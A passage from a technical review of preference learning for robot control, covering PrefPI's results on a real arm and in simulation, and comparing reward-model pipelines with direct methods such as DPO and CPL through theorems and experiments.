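This method doesn't need a log-probability or a substitute for one, because both parts of the network learn by ordinary behavior cloning. It also never trains the policy to avoid rejected attempts, so it can't reduce the loss by getting worse at everything.

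The researchers prove that, in an idealized version of the method, stronger guidance never lowers the expected value of U, a hidden score by which the person is assumed to rank attempts. An attempt with a higher U is at least as likely to be selected. Guidance multiplies the probability of each attempt by its chance of selection raised to the power w, so increasing w moves probability toward attempts with a higher score. The proof assumes that both parts of the network fit their distributions exactly and that guidance applies to whole attempts. In practice, the robot applies guidance within each action, and the unmarked part also learns from older attempts. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the robot still completes its task.

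### Results on a real arm

The researchers used π0.5 to control a WidowX arm that had to put a cube on a plate. The model failed every time without further training, so they first trained it on 100 demonstrations. They then tried three separate preferences:

- **Higher transport.** The cube's maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 cm after three rounds of 50 attempts, and to 20.4 cm after six rounds.
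- **Faster completion.** The average time fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds after five rounds of 30 attempts.
- **Longer throws.** The throwing distance grew to about 4.5 times its original value, with 30 attempts per round.

The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. The increase from 10.7 to 19.8 cm took only 150 labeled attempts, but these contain more information than 150 comparisons. If someone picks 20 of 50 attempts, each of the 20 is preferred to each of the other 30, which gives 600 comparisons per round. The preferences also concerned measurable quantities, and choosing the highest lift is easier and more consistent than judging which of two grasps looks better.

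Steering reduced reliability more in simulation. On LIBERO tasks, the same model lifted a bowl 65% higher within 320 attempts and pushed a plate 106% farther within 200. In most experiments, the policy achieved roughly half of the total change while its success rate was still above 90%. Steering it further lowered the success rate by 20% to 30%.

### Equal numbers of labels

The real-arm tests included no competing methods, so the researchers compared methods on Robomimic tasks, using smaller diffusion policies. Every method got the same number of labeled attempts, and new ones were collected from the current policy in each round. The baselines included filtered cloning, which repeatedly copies the preferred attempts, and a stabilized version of DPO.

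Two other methods learn a reward. FDPP fits a reward model to the preferences, then improves the policy with Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization, an online reinforcement learning algorithm. DSRL uses reinforcement learning to change only the noise from which the policy starts. FDPP made 50 extra attempts per round for reinforcement learning, so it used about twice as much robot experience as PrefPI.

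Three of the tests rewarded behavior that the initial policy rarely or never showed:

| Preference | PrefPI | DPO | FDPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the can farther to one side | Largest change | Smaller change | Smaller change |
| Move the can faster | Largest change | Smaller change | No meaningful improvement |
| Take a wider detour before lifting | Large change, but about 30% success | Smaller change | Largest change, with higher success than PrefPI |

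Filtered cloning and DSRL changed the behavior very little. Cloning can only reinforce what the robot has already done, and DSRL can only select among actions the pretrained policy can generate.

FDPP's result on the detour task shows that a learned reward can still be the better choice for a diffusion policy. The reward model scores every new attempt, so the policy can keep exploring between rounds of labeling. But FDPP did worse than PrefPI in the other two tests, despite its extra experience.

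Filtered cloning did best where the desired behavior was already common. The starting policies succeeded about half the time on Lift, Can and Square, and the preference labels favored successful attempts over failed ones. Filtered cloning and PrefPI had the best results overall, with cloning slightly ahead on Lift and Can. FDPP did much worse, possibly because 50 labeled attempts per round were too few to train an accurate reward model. If some attempts are already good enough, copying them is enough, and guidance adds little.

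How far PrefPI can shift a policy's behavior also depends on how varied that behavior is at the start. In the detour test where the success rate dropped to 30%, the initial detours averaged 1.90 cm and varied by only about 1%. The researchers tested this explanation with two versions of π0.5, each trained on 100 synthetic demonstrations of lifting a bowl about 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After training with PrefPI, the more varied policy lifted the bowl to about 24 cm with over 85% success, while the less varied one reached only about 20 cm and succeeded about half the time.

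## When should learning a reward model first be better in principle?

A reward model learns from the same comparisons that could train the policy directly, so it can't add information about what a person wants. Under ideal conditions it doesn't lose any either, and learning a reward model first produces the same policy as training directly. Which method is better depends on which of those conditions fails.

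### When both routes give the same policy

Suppose a person's comparisons of three grasps imply rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With a temperature of α = 1, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning turns these rewards into a policy whose log-probability drops by 1 from each grasp to the next. A direct method fits the same drops to the comparisons without learning the rewards first. Only one policy has these drops, because its probabilities must sum to 1, so both methods produce the same policy.

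Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two routes also agree for outputs with many steps. They assume that training finds the exact optimum in both stages, and that the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy's summed log-probabilities. Both outputs in a pair must also start from the same state, and every action must have a predictable result. The result then holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover little of the possible behavior.

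The assumption of exact optimization favors the two-stage pipeline. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that computing the exact best policy from a reward requires knowing all the available actions, and a robot arm has a continuous range of them. Reinforcement learning can only approximate that policy. Direct training is approximate too, but it has no second stage in which errors can grow.

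### When a network is too limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two-stage pipeline with direct preference optimization (DPO). It still assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, but allows for networks that can't represent the true reward or the best policy.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
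|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy network can't** | Two-stage does at least as well | Either can win |

If the reward model is accurate, the second stage, policy optimization, searches for the highest-reward policy that the network can represent. A direct method searches for the policy that best predicts the preference labels, which may be a different policy.

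In the earlier example of an obstacle straight ahead, people prefer steering to either side over going straight. If the policy is a bell curve with a fixed width, comparisons favoring left and comparisons favoring right pull its mean equally hard in opposite directions. The plain loss of contrastive preference learning (CPL) is therefore lowest when the mean points straight at the obstacle. A reward model could learn that both sides are good, and reinforcement learning would then settle on one of them.

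More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help the direct method. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs, can't always close this kind of gap either. A more flexible policy can close it, so this argument for learning a reward model first is weaker for diffusion and flow policies.

The advantage shifts to DPO when the reward model is the limited one. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* considers a reward model that is off by as much as ε even at its best. The bound on the two-stage policy's shortfall includes a 2ε term that no amount of data removes. With DPO, the corresponding term can shrink as the data grow if researchers lower the temperature α at the right rate and the policy network is flexible enough.

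Shi and colleagues think the policy is usually more limited than the reward model. A reward model only has to score what happened, while a policy's probabilities have to reflect Q\*, which also includes everything that could happen next. They tested the predictions on a language model with 774 million parameters by freezing some of its layers. The two-stage pipeline did better when they restricted the policy, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model.

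### When comparisons are scarce

Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. The reward is simple because it depends only on reaching the goal without passing through a wall. A few successful routes, each preferred to anything else, may be enough to learn it. The policy must give the right direction in every square, so learning it directly takes comparisons that cover every square. With a reward model, planning can find those directions.

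*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* quantifies this difference for a reward that is a weighted sum of d_R features and a policy whose log-probabilities depend on d_P features. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the two-stage policy falls short by about √(d_R/n). DPO falls short by about d_P/(αn), plus a term that grows with α because the policy has to stay near the reference. The best choice of α brings DPO's shortfall to about √(d_P/n). With 10 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 10,000 comparisons, the shortfall is about 0.03 for the two-stage policy and 0.32 for DPO. DPO would need a million comparisons to reach 0.03. If the reward and the policy have equally many features, the difference disappears.

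Shi and colleagues find a gap even when the numbers of features are equal. In their example, a model chooses two tokens in a row, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. A robot could face a similar problem when it chooses where to put its gripper and then how to close it. Success may depend on a few features, such as whether the can ends up in the gripper. But the value of each gripper position depends on all the grips possible from there, so it may involve every feature.

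A reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of about k log d/n, while DPO's implicit reward has an error of at least about d/n. For k = 10, d = 1,000 and a million comparisons, these errors are 0.00007 and 0.001. However, achieving the smaller error requires searching over subsets of features, which is impractical when d is large. For a practical estimator, Shi and colleagues guarantee only an error of about √(k log d/n), or 0.008, which is worse than DPO's figure. Their lower bound for DPO also applies only once n reaches roughly d². In that range, the proof shows no advantage for a reward model that is practical to train.

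The experiments are more encouraging for reward models. When Shi and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. Swamy and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same comparisons of summaries, starting from the same network. They then generated 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. This raised the win rate by 10 to 12 percentage points over ordinary DPO, without new human labels.

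If the gain from learning a reward model first came from the reward being simpler than the policy, it should vanish when the reward is no simpler. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the gain fell to about one point. They then replaced the judge with a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, and the gain disappeared. A reward model for this formula would have to encode the human-written summaries, and a policy that encoded them could simply output them. These are good tests of the explanation, but both use summaries rather than physical control.

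### What if people judge by regret?

All of these analyses assume that people compare total reward. If people judge short clips by regret, the reward model learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward, and in CPL's framework the optimal advantage is exactly as complicated as the best policy. The reward model for the maze would then have to learn the right direction in every square.

Researchers could still search for a simple reward whose advantages explain the labels, but they would need to estimate the optimal values for every reward they tried. The exception is pairs on which total reward and regret agree, where a simple reward fits the labels whether they reflect total reward or regret. Language-model comparisons are nearly always of this kind, but comparisons of robot clips rarely are. The gains that Swamy and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to robots, even if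 their explanation is correct.

### What the comparisons have to cover

A reward model doesn't remove the need for varied data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that both standard offline routes need comparisons spread over the whole space of prompts and responses to reach the best policy. That space grows exponentially with response length.

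The two routes don't need the pairs to vary in the same features, though. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, the error bound for each route grows if the pairs hardly differ in some combination of that route's features. If the gripper is at the same height in every pair, for example, nobody can learn from the labels how height matters. The two-stage pipeline needs variation in the features that determine the reward, while DPO needs it in all the features that determine the policy.

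Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline direct methods need data with broader coverage than online reinforcement learning on a reward model does, because DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to recorded actions. Swamy and colleagues accept that this explains part of DPO's weaker results, but not all of them. Adding the missing regularization penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and their own experiments used the same regularizer with and without a reward model.

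For robots, this advantage depends on being able to sample new behavior. A language model can do that very easily. A robot's policy can propose new actions in recorded states without moving the robot, but finding out where those actions lead takes a simulator or a real attempt. P-IQL never evaluates an action outside the data, so the advantage shown in the proof doesn't apply to it.

One remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward wherever data are scarce. Xiong and colleagues prove that pessimism makes offline learning efficient in the one-step case, and they derive versions for both reinforcement learning and DPO.

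### Which results reach robots

| Result | What the proof covers | What changes for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes agree (Swamy and colleagues) | Many steps, predictable results, shared start | No guarantee for short clips from different states |
| The more limited network decides (Shi and colleagues) | One step, with the whole answer as the action | A correct reward and perfect reinforcement learning still give the best available policy, but DPO's guarantee may fail |
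| Simple rewards need fewer comparisons (*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*) | One step, or many steps with predictable results | Unproved when results vary by chance |
| Sparse rewards need fewer comparisons (Shi and colleagues) | Two tokens | Unproved for three or more steps |
| Pessimism works offline (Xiong and colleagues) | One step | Longer tasks have far more behavior to cover |

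If people compare total reward, the two-stage pipeline has another advantage when outcomes are partly random. Reinforcement learning averages over many random outcomes, but if the robot's grip slips by chance, a DPO-style loss treats the slip as if the action had caused it.

### Scoring behavior that nobody has compared

A separate reward model can be useful beyond the dataset it was trained on. It can score a robot's new attempts without people judging them, and it can label old recordings. A policy trained by a direct method has an implicit reward that could in principle do the same. Swamy and colleagues found that such implicit rewards predict held-out comparisons less accurately than a separate model does. Using DPO's own implicit reward to pick the best of many DPO-written summaries improved the results, but a separate reward model ranked the summaries much better.

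A reward model that works from video also doesn't require the robot's commands. CPL's loss contains log π(a|s), so every recorded action has to be one that the policy could take. That excludes videos of people and recordings of robots with different joints, unless someone translates the actions.

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used this freedom to train one reward model on more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot and of humans, including many failed attempts. The model takes a written instruction and a video, and estimates for each frame how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which shows the task done better.

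The researchers created the comparisons without labeling any by hand. They paired successful attempts with failures at the same task, and videos that matched an instruction with videos of other tasks. They also played parts of successful videos backward, so that the robot seemed to undo its work. Failed attempts are hard to use in other ways because it is unclear how much progress the robot has made at each moment, but it is much easier to say that a failure is worse than a success.

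On scenes that were not in its training data, Robometer's ranking of attempts had a correlation of 0.64 with the correct order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. The best earlier reward model scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on that model's smaller dataset, so much of the improvement came from the additional data. Liang and colleagues report an average improvement across all their tests of 14% in rank correlation and a relative improvement of 32% in distinguishing successful attempts from poor ones. When they used Robometer to train policies, success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best baseline in each type of test.

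These results strongly support training a reusable judge, but they support the two-stage pipeline less, because Robometer's predicted preferences could instead label comparisons for CPL, as Gemini's did in PLARE. The policy would then benefit from the million recordings without reinforcement learning on step-by-step rewards.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model to keep judgments about different qualities separate. One attempt at setting a table may be faster and another more careful, so asking which is better overall gives an ambiguous answer. Annotators instead name qualities, such as speed or carefulness, in their own words and pick the better attempt for each. The reward model takes a recording and the name of a quality, and returns a score for that quality.

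The policy learns by behavior cloning, with the scores of each recording as extra inputs. To run the robot, the user sets these inputs to high scores. The researchers can then collect new attempts, have people compare them, and repeat. In one simulated task, the initial data showed the robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg or slowly on the right one. The policy learned to place the nut quickly on the right peg, and users could make it use the left peg again without retraining.

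The method beat others that used sparse rewards or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points over four real and two simulated tasks. Part of that gain presumably comes from getting several answers for each pair of recordings instead of one. A direct method could also train a policy on separately named preferences, but the comparison doesn't show how well that would work.

### Fresh comparisons instead of a reward model

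Direct methods can also learn from new behavior if people keep comparing it, as PPL's online version and PrefPI do. Xiong and colleagues' iterative DPO, which repeatedly gathers new comparisons, outperformed ordinary DPO on language models. Shi and colleagues prove that when the reward model and the policy are equally limited, online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and a two-stage pipeline with a fixed reward model. Online DPO can concentrate on the outputs the current policy produces, whereas the fixed reward model spreads its limited capacity over all the original data.

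DPO's formula still doesn't hold in general when actions have unpredictable results. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* avoids the formula altogether. Each update of its main algorithm, ZPG, has four steps:

1. Make a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Run the old and the changed policy N times each, and pair up the attempts.
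3. Show each pair to M people, and convert their votes into a difference in return. If 60% prefer the changed policy's attempt, the Bradley-Terry model gives log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.
4. Average these differences. If the average is positive, move the parameters in the direction of the change, and if it is negative, move them the opposite way.

This works in random environments because it relies only on what happened when the robot ran. It does assume that people compare whole attempts by total reward, and that the formula for their errors is known. For a policy with d parameters, attempts of H steps and T updates, the expected squared gradient is at most on the order of

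Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

A small gradient means that no small change would improve the policy much. The policy could still be far from the best one, so this is a weaker guarantee than those for the idealized methods above.

The approach also needs a lot of human labeling. For a policy with only 1,000 parameters, getting the second term down to about 1 would take roughly 10¹² votes per pair, even ignoring the logarithm. This is a worst-case bound, and the approach did better than DPO and PPO in the researchers' simulations with random outcomes. But the bound shows how much human labeling a reward model can save.

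### Rewards without a reward model

*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a rule that gives every step of a preferred segment a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected segment −1. Any offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on these rewards.

They prove that the rule is optimal if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair appears twice in the data. In the example of the two clips, the rewards for the two steps of clip A add up to 2, and those for clip B add up to −2. No permitted rewards could separate the clips further, so none could predict the label better.

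The proof treats all steps as unrelated, however similar they are. Suppose clips A, B, C and D are ranked from best to worst, but people compare only A with B and C with D. The rule then gives B −1 and C +1, although B is better. A reward network might correct this by generalizing from other good clips that resemble B. With the rule, any such correction has to come from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

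Xu and colleagues also show that the rule is closely related to ordinary reward modeling. For any one comparison, fitting a reward network to the binary labels updates the network in the same direction as fitting it to the preference. Only the size of the update differs, because the preference loss gives less weight to pairs that the network already ranks correctly. They also find that inverse preference learning uses the labels in the same way if its loss is linear instead of logistic.

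CPL fits the same pattern. With no discounting, its update gives preferred and rejected actions equal and opposite weights, so in effect it uses +1 and −1 as advantages. Binary reward labeling uses the same values as rewards, so reinforcement learning also learns which actions lead to high-reward states later. The two families therefore get much the same signal from a comparison and differ mainly in whether they use it to plan.

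On nine hopping, walking and running datasets with simulated labels, binary labeling scored a total of 587, compared with 506 for a reward model and 765 for the true rewards. Inverse preference learning scored only 351, but on one hopping dataset it scored 7.5, far below the 73.6 in Hejna and Sadigh's own tests with human labels. Binary labeling also matched or beat the reward model when clips appeared in several comparisons, a case the proof of optimality doesn't cover. At least on these datasets, the planning seems to matter more than the reward network.
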